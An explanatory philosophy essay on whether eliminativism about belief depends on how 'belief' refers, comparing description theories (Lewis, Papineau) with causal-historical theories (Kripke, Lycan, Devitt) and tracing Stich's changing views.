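# Does the truth of eliminativism about belief depend on how the word "belief" refers?

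## What eliminativism claims and why a theory of reference seems to matter

Eliminativism, or eliminative materialism, is the thesis that beliefs, desires and similar mental states do not exist. Its best-known advocates are the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, and Stephen Stich sympathised with it for some years. William Lycan, a critic, describes it as materialism plus the claim that no human or animal has ever believed, hoped or wished anything. He adds that no philosopher accepts this without qualification, and that its supporters treat it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

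Eliminativists hold that there are no beliefs, just as there are no witches and no phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning bodies gave off. In *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), Stich gave a second wording for anyone who dislikes talk of beliefs as things, on which phrases such as "believes that snow is white" are never true of anyone. Both versions have wide consequences. For example, historians may ask whether Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. Stich and Ravenscroft point out in *What is folk psychology?* (1994) that if eliminativism is right, neither explanation can be correct, since Lincoln had no wants and no thoughts.

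Some milder views are easy to confuse with eliminativism. A philosopher who says that beliefs are brain states is not an eliminativist, because brain states exist. Someone can also think belief is a poor category for science without being an eliminativist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives weeds as a parallel. The category is too subjective to be useful in botany, but weeds still exist.

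### Folk psychology and its terms

Folk psychology is the set of everyday assumptions about beliefs, desires and how they produce action. A typical assumption is that a person who wants something and believes a certain act is the best way to get it tends to perform that act unless something interferes. People rely on such assumptions whenever they explain why a friend took the early bus or guess what a rival will do next.

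Hardly anyone outside philosophy would call this a theory. The idea that it is one goes back in large part to Wilfrid Sellars, who in 1956 made up a story about how the theory began. In the story, our ancestors have a language that covers only public objects and behaviour. A genius among them, Jones, notices that people act intelligently even when they say nothing, and proposes that inner episodes, rather like silent speech, lie behind both what they say and what they do silently. The others learn to apply Jones's theory to their neighbours, and later to themselves, until each can report "I am thinking that it will rain" without first observing any behaviour. People with that history could talk about their thoughts just as people do now, and their sincere reports could still be mistaken. Stich and Ravenscroft go further than Sellars and argue that if Jones's theory was a bad one, the reports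 could all be mistaken.

An obvious difficulty is that nobody can recite the theory. The usual answer borrows from cognitive science, where researchers explain many abilities by principles that people use but cannot state, with grammar as the standard example.

If folk psychology is a theory, then "belief" is a theoretical term, a word that gets its meaning from its place in a theory. The standard argument for eliminativism starts there:

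1. "Belief" and "desire" are theoretical terms of folk psychology.
2. Folk psychology is a seriously mistaken theory.
3. So there are no beliefs and no desires.

Both premises are controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the eliminativist could use a weaker version of the first. It would be enough that people have a concept of belief, that the concept assigns certain properties to beliefs, and that nothing in the world comes close to having those properties.

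### An example of the alleged error

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) make the second premise concrete by naming a mistake. They read folk psychology as assuming that beliefs are separate states, each with its own content, which can act as causes one at a time. They call this assumption propositional modularity.

In their example, a butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. He infers that the butler is lying. According to common sense, either belief alone could have led him to this conclusion, or both could have, and there is normally a fact about which did. Common sense treats action in the same way. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research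 assistant. Either desire could have led her to go to the office on a given day, and perhaps only one of them did.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a small neural network, a system of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. They trained it on sixteen coded sentences, ten of them true ("Dogs have fur") and six false ("Fish have legs"), until it gave an output above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answer for some sentences it had not been trained on, such as "Cats have legs".

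Yet no separate part of this network stores the information that dogs have fur. Each connection helps to encode many sentences, and each answer depends on many connections. The authors say it makes no sense to ask whether the stored item about dogs' fur helped to cause a particular answer. They trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". Its connection strengths differed from the first network's in many places, and no particular differences could be identified as the new item. By contrast, in a semantic network, an older kind of memory model, each proposition has its own node, which a modeller can delete without changing the rest.

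The networks were toy models, and the thesis was that if models of this kind give the best account of human memory, then folk psychology is wrong about something central to it. The paper offers no argument that they do give the best account, but the discussion below assumes that they do.

### Why the conclusion does not follow

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a theory can be badly false about things that exist. Ramsey and colleagues say so themselves. Astronomers before Copernicus were very wrong about what the planets are and how they move, but it would be "something of a joke" to say that Copernicus and Galileo showed that Ptolemy's planets do not exist. Similarly, physicists rejected much of what people had thought about light and identified it with electromagnetic radiation, but they never concluded that light does not exist. People did conclude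 that demons do not exist, since nothing in modern accounts of mental disorder resembles a malevolent spirit closely enough for anyone to say that it is what demons turned out to be.

So the eliminativist has to show that beliefs are like demons and unlike light. Stich and Ravenscroft mention a possible intermediate step, that a mature science of the mind will not refer to beliefs, but they say it is hard to find explicit arguments from that step to the conclusion that beliefs don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues propose comparing the old theory's entities with the new theory's, and concluding that the old ones don't exist if the two differ "deeply and fundamentally". They concede that nobody has a way to measure how deep a difference is, and that the verdict is a judgement call.

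A theory of reference seems to offer a firmer way to decide whether there are beliefs. Reference is the relation between a word and what it stands for. "Queen Elizabeth I" refers to one woman, and "is a sheep" refers to the animals it is true of, namely all sheep, past, present and future. Beliefs would therefore seem to exist if and only if "is a belief" refers to something. Theories of reference try to specify what must be the case for a word to refer, and two of them have dominated this debate.

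According to the description theory, a term refers to whatever satisfies all or most of the descriptions its users associate with it, and to nothing if nothing comes close. For example, "bachelor" applies to whoever fits the description "unmarried man". For a theoretical term, the descriptions come from the theory it belongs to. The philosopher David Lewis gave this idea an exact logical form.

According to the causal-historical theory, a term refers to whatever its use traces back to causally, even if users describe that thing wrongly. Speakers attach a word to something through a causal encounter with a sample (a grounding) and then pass the word on. People who thought that water was one of four elements were still talking about water, because that was the stuff they and their predecessors had drunk, washed in and named.

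The two theories often agree, but they disagree about what a word refers to when the descriptions are false of the thing at the other end of the causal chain. Suppose that the biblical story of Jonah grew, by exaggeration, out of the life of an unexciting man whom no fish ever swallowed, and that somebody else, unknown to the storytellers, really did survive three days inside a great fish. On the description theory "Jonah" refers to the survivor, while on the causal-historical theory it refers to the unexciting man.

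"Belief" may be in a similar position. If folk psychology is badly wrong, nothing fits most of what it says about beliefs. On the description theory, "belief" then refers to nothing, which gives the eliminativist the missing premise. On the causal-historical theory, "belief" could refer to some inner state that folk psychology describes badly, and the argument would then fail even if both of its stated premises were true. In *Replies to Critics* (2009), Stich credits Lycan with pointing out in 1988 that the conclusion does not follow from the premises alone, and that most eliminativists were filling the gap with a description theory, usually without saying so. Lycan leaned towards the causal-historical theory and expected "belief" to refer. Other theories explain reference by the information a state carries or by its biological function, so refuting one of the two main theories would not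 establish the other.

### Stich's changes of mind

Stich's views on this question changed considerably, so readers who know only one of the papers can easily attribute the wrong position to him.

Stich's 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science: The Case Against Belief* argued that everyday descriptions of what people believe are vague, sensitive to context and relative to the observer, and so make a poor basis for a science of behaviour. One of its cases drew on a real patient, Mrs T, who had lost most of her memory. She would say that President McKinley was assassinated, when asked what had happened to him, but could not say whether assassinated people die. Stich thought that common sense would no longer credit her with the belief that McKinley was assassinated, because such descriptions depend on how closely a person's whole stock of beliefs resembles the speaker's own. Even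 if the book's argument is right, it shows at most that belief is an unscientific category. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, Stich recognised at the time that this is not enough to show that there are no beliefs. Nobody doubts that chairs exist, even though no science has a use for the category.

In their 1990 paper, Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued for the stronger conclusion, in its conditional form. Lycan's objection was in print by then, and they addressed it in a note. They thought that his view made it too hard to eliminate anything, and that some rival views made it too easy. As Stich later summarised their position, the right account of reference had to lie somewhere in between.

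A year later, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich called that response a mistake. He now doubted that there was a right account of reference for such cases. Because philosophers test theories of reference against intuitive judgements about examples like Jonah, Stich inferred that they are describing an unstated theory that guides those judgements, a folk semantics. He saw no reason to expect that theory to settle whether a word in a badly false theory refers. He suggested imagining the tenets of a theory you accept failing one after another, and asking at each stage whether its central term still refers to anything. In his experience most people end up with no clear view, though he admitted that he lacked the data to prove it. If he was right, and if folk psychology is as bad as eliminativists say, then "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false.

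Stich had a second, independent worry. The relation that intuition picks out as reference is one of many possible ways of pairing words with things, and "belief" might refer to something under some pairings but not others. If the intuitive relation is special only because people happen to favour it, he could not see why anyone should care whether "belief" refers under it.

Both doubts damaged eliminativism, but the first did so only because Stich still assumed that the truth of eliminativism depends on what "belief" refers to. On that assumption, if the reference of "belief" is indeterminate, so is the truth of eliminativism. He then gave up the assumption. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) he argued that neither a description of folk semantics nor anything then available from the sciences could serve as the theory of reference that the eliminativist's argument needs, and he rejected the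 argument. He and the philosopher Michael Bishop generalised the point in *The Flight to Reference* (1998). They reject every argument that starts from a substantive theory of reference and ends with a conclusion about what exists, unless its author first shows that reference, as the theory defines it, satisfies the principle that something is an F if and only if "is an F" refers to it. They say nobody has tried to show this. They therefore reject Lycan's argument that beliefs exist as well as the eliminativist's argument that they do not.

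In *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, a review of Stich's essays, Bermúdez points to an influence on Stich besides reference, namely his growing interest in the possibility that folk psychology is partly a skill of imagining oneself in another's place, since a skill cannot be false. Bermúdez complains that Stich never explained what was wrong with his older case against a scientific role for belief, which did not rest on a theory of reference. In his 2009 replies, Stich partly answers this by citing flourishing research on how people form beliefs and preferences, and on how children come to understand minds, as science that appears to use the everyday notion of belief successfully. He calls it a puzzle how this research could succeed if the notion is as unruly as he had argued in 1983.

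In his reply to Jackson (2009), Stich says that he is no longer inclined to think that the truth of eliminativism, or of any other claim about what exists, is "linked in any interesting way" to the search for the correct theory of reference. Jackson maintains in that chapter, *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference*, that the two are connected. He allows many notions of reference for other purposes, but thinks that one of them must have priority when the question is what there is.

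## The description theory: when a false theory leaves "belief" referring to nothing

The description theory gives the eliminativist the missing premise only if it allows little error, and its best-developed versions allow quite a lot.

### How a theory can define its own terms

Philosophers call the standard version for theoretical terms the Ramsey-Carnap-Lewis account. The basic idea came from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s, not the Ramsey who wrote with Stich and Garon. Rudolf Carnap developed it, and *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis 1970) turned it into a general method of definition. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) illustrated the method with a detective story.

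A detective gathers everyone in the drawing room and announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z", and the detective does not explain them, but they can follow the story because they understand all the other words. If they learn that the whole story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. If the story is not even roughly true of any three people, the names refer to nobody.

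The same steps give a definition of any theoretical term F:

1. Collect the assumptions that contain F and join them into one long sentence, T(F).
2. Replace F with the variable x wherever it occurs. The result, T(x), describes a role that something might or might not fill.
3. Let F refer to the one thing that fills the role. If nothing fills it, F refers to nothing.

The definition is therefore:

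F = the x such that T(x)

In words, F is the one and only thing of which all the collected assumptions are true.

Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, uses "atom" as an example. Suppose the word gets its meaning from the assumptions that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemical means can separate, that each element has its own kind of atom, and that atoms of different kinds combine in simple whole-number ratios. Replacing "atoms" with x in these assumptions leaves a description of x, and "atom" refers to whatever fits that description.

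Most theories introduce several terms at once and use each to help explain the others. For example, people explain what beliefs do partly by mentioning desires, and vice versa. To avoid circularity, Lewis replaces all the new terms with variables simultaneously. In *Reduction of Mind*, he imagines a folk psychology with only three names for mental states, L, M and N. It describes one complicated role for a trio of states, and M refers to the second state in whichever trio fills that role. Lewis at first held that the names refer to nothing if two trios fill the role. He later leaned towards calling them ambiguous, at least in some cases.

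The method works only if some words in the theory already have a meaning. In the detective's story, these are all the words except the three names. In folk psychology, they are the words for what people perceive, how their bodies move and what causes what.

### Why the theory does not become true by definition

Papineau shows that defining "atom" as whatever fits atomic theory does not make the theory true by definition in the way that "bachelors are unmarried" is. Given the definition, the claim that atoms have the three listed features is equivalent to the claim that there are things with those features. Chemists could not have learned that such things exist from the definition alone. The smallest separable parts of matter might not have differed from element to element, and they might have combined in irregular proportions.

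Carnap had already separated the two parts of such a theory. One part is a factual claim that something fills the role, which philosophers now call the Ramsey sentence:

There is an x such that T(x).

The other part only settles what to call the thing, if there is one:

If there is an x such that T(x), then T(F).

Only the conditional is true by definition, and someone who thinks the theory is completely wrong can still accept it. Lewis modified both parts so that they require exactly one thing to fill the role, and added that F refers to nothing if nothing does.

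A term that refers to nothing still has a meaning. Lewis compares such terms to the phrase "the moon of Venus". Venus has no moon, but we know what would have to be true for the phrase to refer. For the same reason, a chemist who stops believing in phlogiston can say that there is no such thing without changing what the word means. Eliminativists need this point too, because when they say that there are no beliefs, they want to use "belief" in its ordinary sense and deny that it refers to anything.

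### From folk psychology to "belief"

Lewis proposes defining mental terms by collecting the platitudes about how mental states relate to perception, to behaviour and to each other. A typical platitude is that someone in such-and-such mental states who receives such-and-such stimuli tends to go into certain further states and behave in a certain way. He includes only platitudes that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows, because he thinks the meanings of words are common knowledge in this sense.

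Nobody introduced "belief" the way the detective introduced "X". Lewis agrees that Sellars's story about Jones, the genius who invents the theory of mind, is a myth. He calls it a good myth if mental words mean what they would have meant had the story been true. He adopts the working hypothesis that they do, but has not tested it.

Lewis argues that if mental words work like theoretical terms, then it is true by definition that either there are no pains, beliefs and so on, or most of the platitudes about them are true. He also holds that folk psychology defines the mental terms together, so if it fails, none of them refers to anything. Eliminativists usually aim their arguments at beliefs and desires, but on Lewis's definition a failure bad enough to leave "belief" without a referent would also leave "pain" without one. An eliminativist who still wants to say that pains exist would have to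 define "pain" separately.

Cohnitz (2007), in *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?*, adds a premise of this kind to the eliminativist's argument, and this changes one of the original premises. The eliminativist must now show that nothing comes close to fitting folk psychology, which is much harder than showing that folk psychology is seriously mistaken. Cohnitz also warns that there are many description theories, and that it is not obvious that all of them support the eliminativist.

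### How much error is too much

On the strictest version of the description theory, a single false assumption about beliefs is enough to leave "belief" without a referent. Eliminativism is then almost certainly true, but for a reason that has little to do with the mind. As Stich pointed out in 1991, nobody ever expected common sense to be right about everything. He added that every theory people now accept probably contains a few false claims. If a few false claims were enough to leave a theory's terms without referents, very likely nothing that anyone now believes in would exist. Stich called this view "pan-eliminativism" and thought it quite mad.

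Lewis never held the strict version. In the 1972 paper, he supposes that the detective made one little mistake. Y went to the attic at 11:37, but the detective said it was 11:17. The story is now true of nobody, but it would be silly to conclude that X, Y and Z do not exist. Lewis therefore lets the names refer to the trio that comes nearest to fitting the story, provided that no other trio comes as near and that it comes near enough. He does not define "near enough", and remarks that the idea is hard to analyse but easy to understand.

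Lewis suggests several ways of building this tolerance into a definition. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, he proposes replacing the original theory with a slightly weaker one that is true of exactly those things that nearly fit the original. For folk psychology, he proposes that a state need only fit most of the platitudes, no matter which. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) applies the idea to "Jack the Ripper". If nobody did everything the detective says the Ripper did, the name might refer to the man who came closest. If two imperfect candidates come equally close, Lewis lets the name refer indeterminately to both.

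Lewis discusses the mental case most explicitly in *Reduction of Mind*. He holds that if no state perfectly deserves the name "belief", the name goes to a state that deserves it imperfectly, and that it refers to nothing only if no state comes anywhere near deserving it. He accepts that the boundary is vague. For example, he supposes it is indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen or to nothing. But he has no doubt that folk psychology is accurate enough for "belief" to refer. People are physically capable of all sorts of bizarre behaviour, and anyone who relies on folk psychology will correctly predict that they seldom engage in it. He concludes that folk psychology is largely right as far as it goes.

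That record of prediction is good evidence for the assumptions that connect perception, belief, desire and behaviour. It is weaker evidence that beliefs are separate inner causes, because a mind without separately stored beliefs might behave in much the same way, as Ramsey, Stich and Garon's small network suggests. So Lewis could be right that folk psychology predicts behaviour well, and the eliminativist could still be right that it misdescribes what goes on inside the mind.

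### Which assumptions count most

In his proposal about "most" platitudes, Lewis treats them all as equally important. Papineau objects that there is nothing special about more than half, and that nobody has a good way to count assumptions. He suggests ranking them by importance. Something would then qualify as the referent of F if it scored reasonably high, and satisfying an important assumption would add more to the score than satisfying an unimportant one. "Reasonably high" would remain vague.

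This example and its numbers are invented. Suppose brain scientists find one kind of inner state that is the best candidate for belief. Of six common assumptions about beliefs, four are true of it and two are false. The table gives two sets of weights for the assumptions, each adding up to 100.

| Assumption about beliefs | True of the candidate? | Even-handed weights | Weights that stress separate causes |
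|---|---|---|---|
| Perception produces them | Yes | 20 | 10 |
| Together with desires, they produce action | Yes | 25 | 20 |
| They can be true or false | Yes | 20 | 15 |
| People can usually report them | Yes | 10 | 5 |
| They are separate states that act as causes one at a time | No | 15 | 40 |
| People can usually tell which belief led them to act | No | 10 | 10 |
| **Candidate's score** | | **75** | **50** |

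The candidate scores 75 on the even-handed weights. If a state needs 60 points to count as belief, "belief" refers to the candidate and eliminativism is false. If it needs 80, "belief" refers to nothing and eliminativism is true. The candidate scores 50 on the weights that stress separate causes, so it fails at both thresholds. It passes on Lewis's simple rule because it satisfies four of the six assumptions.

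Two people could agree on all the facts about the brain, and on the description theory, and still disagree about whether there are beliefs because they set the threshold or the weights differently. The example also shows why it is difficult to count assumptions. If beliefs do not act as causes one at a time, there is often no fact about which one led a person to act, and so nothing for that person to know. Someone could reasonably treat the two false assumptions as a single error, and the candidate would then get four out of five.

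Lewis (1972) considers a case in which one platitude outweighs the rest. He supposes that people regard it as essential that nobody ever believes they are in pain without being in pain. If this platitude is important enough, a set of states that ever violates it does not even nearly fit folk psychology, and a person whose states violated it would have no mental states at all. Lewis neither endorses nor rejects the supposition, but it shows that his account could support eliminativism because of a single error, if that error concerned something important enough.

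Philosophers disagree about how important separate causation is to folk psychology. Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought it was central. Andy Clark, to whom Stich was replying in 1991, agreed that we must be able to pick out particular beliefs as causes of particular actions, but denied that this requires separate states in the head. He proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Both claims could be true even if the person's beliefs were stored in a network in which no part stores just one belief.

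If Clark is right, the candidate in the table may satisfy more of folk psychology than its score suggests. Stich objected that Clark's proposal fails when a person has another reason that could have led to the same conclusion. Inspector Clouseau may have inferred that the butler was lying only because of what he believed about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. Clark also required a true believer to grasp the concepts involved and have a conscious mental life. So even people who work on the question disagree about what belongs in the list of assumptions.

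The list can also include assumptions about causes outside the theory's usual subject matter. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis allows the description that goes with "beech tree" to include being the causal source, in a certain way, of the speaker's uses of that term. If the description of belief had a similar clause, the candidate could satisfy part of it just by being the state that people have been responding to when they talk about beliefs. Such a description theory would be less favourable to the eliminativist than one limited to the six assumptions in the table.

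Finally, a theory's assumptions change over time, and Lewis considers whether its terms should keep their original meanings or take their meanings from the current version. Suppose people gave up the assumption that beliefs are separate causes. If "belief" takes its meaning from the current version, the candidate would then fit the definition better, and eliminativism would become harder to defend without any change in the brain. But Lewis finds it peculiar that meanings would change all the time without anyone noticing. If the original version fixes the meaning, the word can still refer after the theory is corrected only if a near fit is enough. Lewis thinks either view is defensible, though each has drawbacks. Relying on the original version is especially awkward for "belief", because folk psychology has no known first version.

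### When vagueness does no harm

If nothing settles which assumptions define a term, it may seem that nothing settles what the term refers to. Papineau argues that this usually does not follow. He sorts the assumptions that people make about Fs into three groups:

- defining assumptions, which a thing must satisfy to be an F;
- non-defining assumptions, which could turn out to be false of Fs without casting any doubt on whether there are Fs;
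- unsettled assumptions, for which usage does not decide whether they are part of the definition.

Papineau regards the sorting as an empirical matter, which one could test by asking speakers what they would say if some assumption turned out to be false. If they answer that there would be no Fs, the assumption is defining. If they answer that people had been wrong about Fs, it is non-defining, and if they are unsure, it is unsettled. He expects the borders between the groups to be blurred too, and thinks that a ranking is probably more realistic. But the simple division is enough to show when vagueness matters.

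Leaving some assumptions unsettled does no harm if exactly one thing satisfies the defining assumptions and it also satisfies the unsettled ones. Suppose that the three assumptions about atoms given earlier are defining, and that it is unsettled whether an atom must have a nucleus. The things that satisfy the three assumptions do have nuclei, so people who include the nucleus in the definition and people who leave it out are talking about the same things. They would disagree only about whether the smallest chemical parts of an imagined world would be atoms if those parts had no nucleus. Papineau does not think science needs to answer that.

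Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, reaches a very similar view about colour words. He accepts that there is no sharp way to tell which parts of the everyday theory of colour are non-negotiable and which are provisional, but says this is harmless within limits. He is sure that the limits hold because he regards the existence of colours as more certain than any philosophical argument against it. Someone could take the same attitude to beliefs, but this would not persuade an eliminativist, who denies that the existence of beliefs is that certain.

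### What Papineau concludes about "belief"

The harmless case depends on luck, because something in the world has to satisfy both the defining and the unsettled assumptions. Papineau describes two ways this can fail to happen.

Sometimes too many things satisfy the defining assumptions. Several kinds of DNA segments satisfy the undisputed criteria for being a gene, and choosing between them requires further assumptions. Likewise, both rest mass and relativistic mass fit Newton's definition of mass as proportional to the amount of matter.

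In other cases something satisfies the defining assumptions but not the unsettled ones. People used to assume that the shortest path between two points would also obey Euclid's geometry, so they had no reason to decide whether a straight line had to do both. Physicists then discovered that the shortest paths in physical space do not obey Euclid's geometry. One could now say either that there are no straight lines in physical space or that there are and they are not Euclidean, and past usage does not favour either answer.

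Papineau thinks that "belief" could be in the same position as "straight line". He supposes that it is unsettled whether beliefs must have the internal causal structure that Ramsey, Stich and Garon describe and, for the sake of argument, that the brain states which satisfy the undisputed criteria for belief lack this structure. It would then be indeterminate whether "belief" refers to those states, and so whether there are any beliefs. Stich had reached a similar verdict from people's intuitions about reference. Papineau agrees, but his argument does not support Stich's further suspicion that reference is not worth caring about.

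The conclusion depends on two suppositions. The first is that the connectionists (researchers who model the mind with networks of this kind) are right about the brain, which Papineau does not think they are. If they are wrong, the same states may satisfy all the assumptions, and "belief" refers to them without difficulty. The second, which he does not test, is that the assumption about causal structure is unsettled. If speakers' answers to his questions showed that it was a defining assumption, and the connectionists were right, there would be no beliefs. If it was non-defining, there would be beliefs, but people would have been wrong about how they work. The description theory is compatible with all of these outcomes.

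When a discovery does make a term indeterminate, Papineau would refine the term's definition, but he doubts that there is a right way to do it. Scientists once thought that caloric and electricity were both fluids that flow between bodies. When neither turned out to be a fluid, scientists kept the word "electricity" and gave up "caloric". Papineau finds no principle behind the difference. He suspects that people keep a tradition's words when they want to present themselves as continuing it, and say that its objects do not exist when they want to break with it.

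The science itself is still not a matter of taste, because anyone can state the findings in a Ramsey sentence, without the disputed word. They could say that there is a state which perception produces and which guides action together with desire, and that this state does not divide into separate causes. One psychologist might conclude that there are no beliefs, and another that beliefs are not separate causes. On Papineau's account, they would be proposing different ways to use the word "belief", and neither would be mistaken about the mind.

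## The causal-historical theory: how "belief" could refer despite the errors

On the description theory, whether there are beliefs depends on how much of folk psychology is true and on which parts of it matter most. The causal-historical theory makes it depend instead on what people were in causal contact with when they used the word "belief". The word could then refer to something even if nearly everything people say about that thing is wrong.

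### How a word comes to refer to a kind

Saul Kripke and Keith Donnellan proposed the theory for proper names in the early 1970s. Kripke and Hilary Putnam extended it to words for natural kinds, which are groupings that exist in nature and support scientific generalisations, such as gold, water and tigers. Michael Devitt, who later developed the theory in detail, sets it out in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998). In outline, it works like this:

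1. Someone introduces a word for a kind, usually while perceiving samples of it. This is the word's first grounding.
2. Other people learn the word from that person and pass it on, a process known as transmission.
3. The word refers to everything that has the same sort of internal structure as the samples.

For gold, that structure is having atomic number 79. People referred to gold long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, and someone who has never seen any can refer to it too. Learners do not need a true description of the kind, and they can forget who taught them the word. But Kripke did require that they intend to use the word for the same thing as their teacher. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, repeats Kripke's example of a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and starts a new chain by giving it to a pet aardvark.

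For water, the theory amounts to this:

x is water if and only if x is the same kind of stuff as the samples that people named "water"

A community could wrongly think that water is an element, that it falls from an ocean above the sky, that boiling destroys it and that a spirit lives in every spring. Its members would still be talking about H2O, because their samples were H2O. A chemist who corrected them would be telling them something new about water. By contrast, a liquid on another planet could look and taste like water without being water, if it had a different molecular structure.

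Kripke thought the same about cats. If they turned out to be demons planted by a magician, he would conclude that cats exist but are not animals. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, quotes a real example from Richard Miller. Medieval European scientists were badly mistaken about the underlying nature of magnets, but they had to be referring to magnets to be mistaken about them.

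### Lycan's argument

Lycan applied the theory to folk psychology in his 1988 book *Judgement and Justification*. He held that the word "belief" points vaguely to a natural kind that people do not yet understand well and that psychologists will identify only when their science is mature. He expected this kind to be some information-bearing inner state, perhaps with only a few of the properties that common sense attributes to beliefs.

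Lycan also had a more specific theory of belief. According to Stich's 1993 review of the book, Lycan thought that to believe something is to have a mechanism that stores, and can play back, an inner representation structured like a sentence. Devitt accepts the same view in *On Removing Puzzles About Belief Ascription* (1990) and calls these representations mental sentences. The view would be in doubt if human memory worked like the small network that Ramsey, Stich and Garon built, in which no part stores just one sentence. But Lycan's view of reference would then let him say that beliefs exist and that he had been wrong about what they are, as people were once wrong about water.

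Lycan used the causal-historical theory both to reject the eliminativist's argument and to argue that beliefs exist. Rejecting the argument is the easier task, since the causal-historical theory takes away the eliminativist's missing premise. This does not show that there are beliefs, because "belief" could fail to refer for some other reason. The positive argument, as Bishop and Stich reconstruct it, goes roughly like this:

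1. A term such as "belief" refers to the kind of thing that its use traces back to in the right way.
2. The use of "belief" traces back in that way to some kind of information-bearing inner state.
3. So "is a belief" refers to states of that kind.
4. Something is a belief if and only if "is a belief" refers to it.
5. So there are beliefs.

Premise 2 is a prediction about psychology, and no theory of reference can establish it. Premise 4 applies the disquotation principle, a general principle linking reference to existence, to beliefs. Bishop and Stich object here, because Lycan does not show that the relation described in premise 1 satisfies that principle.

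In *Troubles with the Natural-Kind Approach*, Hensel gives a version of the argument that starts from the premise that "belief" is a natural-kind term. This could mean that people use the word as if it stood for a natural kind, or that it really does stand for one. Evidence about how people speak could support only the first, weaker reading, but Lycan's conclusion requires the second.

### Why "belief" would not refer to just any inner state

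On the causal-historical theory, an inner state is a candidate for what "belief" refers to only if people's use of the word traces back to states of that kind. Being an inner state is not enough, since people have inner states that control their blood sugar and keep them upright, and nobody thinks that these are beliefs. A brain could contain many information-bearing states without containing any that meet the condition.

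The theory does not require the referent to be an inner state either. When people talk about what someone believes, they might be responding to a public commitment that the person took on by saying certain things, and that others can hold them to. Zawidzki argues that belief could be a kind made up of such commitments, since they are inevitable in any population that uses language to coordinate. So when Lycan expects "belief" to turn out to refer to an inner state, he is adding a further hypothesis about what people have been responding to.

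If a word referred to whatever causes the events that people use it to explain, hardly any word would fail to refer. In an early example mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reader of the philosopher Richard Rorty took him to be arguing that talk about sensations denotes brain states, much as talk about Zeus's thunderbolts supposedly denotes electrical discharges. The encyclopedia calls this a questionable view of reference. Papineau similarly objects that the causal-historical theory threatens to make "spirit possession" refer to psychological disturbance and "phlogiston" refer to a gas, when neither term refers to anything. Someone who thinks that "belief" is more like "water" than like "spirit possession" needs to explain the difference.

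### Samples that nobody observes

People could see and touch samples of water when they introduced the word "water", but nobody has ever pointed to a belief inside someone's head. This difference does not help Lycan. In the 1993 review, Stich notes that causal-historical accounts usually begin with a person who perceives an example of the thing they are naming. He had no idea how such accounts would explain the reference of symbols used by small subsystems of the mind. The word "belief" raises a similar problem.

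Perhaps people ground the word in their own case, for example by noticing that they think it will rain. *How We Make Our Ideas Clear* (2014) cites evidence from child development that we first know objects and properties in the outer world, and come to grasp mental events much later. In Sellars's story, likewise, people learn to report their own thoughts only after they have learnt Jones's theory. This does not rule out grounding by introspection, since people could still ground the word later. But by then they have already learnt a theory of what they are supposed to find, and it may affect what they think they notice.

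Alternatively, people might ground the word through the effects of beliefs. Doctors can name a disease when they have seen only its symptoms, and someone might use "belief" for whatever made a neighbour take an umbrella. But many things made the neighbour take the umbrella, including a wish to stay dry and a working arm. To single out one of them, the speaker needs at least a rough description, such as "the state that represents the weather". If no inner state fits even that description, the naming may fail.

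Papineau points out that some scientific terms came into use before anyone had the right sort of contact with their referents. Physicists introduced "neutrino", "positron" and "quark" for hypothetical things that were supposed to play certain roles, before any experiment had directly revealed them. There was no sample to name, so a description must have fixed what each term referred to. If Sellars's story is a good guide to the meaning of "belief", then "belief" is also a term of this sort, because in the story Jones introduces talk of thoughts to explain behaviour.

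A causal theorist can accept these cases. In his encyclopedia entry, Devitt allows that people can introduce a word by describing its referent, and that others can then pass it on in the usual way. Later experiments can also ground the word in real samples, as they did for "neutrino". But if people introduced "belief" with a description from folk psychology, a serious error in that description could have left the word without a referent. Lycan would have to show that the description was accurate enough, or that people later grounded the word in some other way.

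### Which kind the samples belong to

Even if people did ground "belief" in samples, each sample would belong to many kinds at once. Devitt and Kim Sterelny give the example of an echidna, which is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate. If someone points at an echidna and introduces a word, what makes the word refer to echidnas and not to all mammals? Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker must name the animal as an echidna and not as a mammal.

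The problem also arises for the state that made the neighbour take the umbrella. It might be at once a belief about the weather, a memory, a representation and an information-bearing state. If "belief" refers to all information-bearing states, a great many things have beliefs. Lycan accepted some surprising results of this sort. According to Stich's review, Lycan's account suggests that parts of a person's perceptual system have beliefs about which way the eyeballs are pointing. If the word refers to a narrower kind, these parts and machines may have no beliefs. Beliefs would exist on either reading, but which things have them would depend on the reading.

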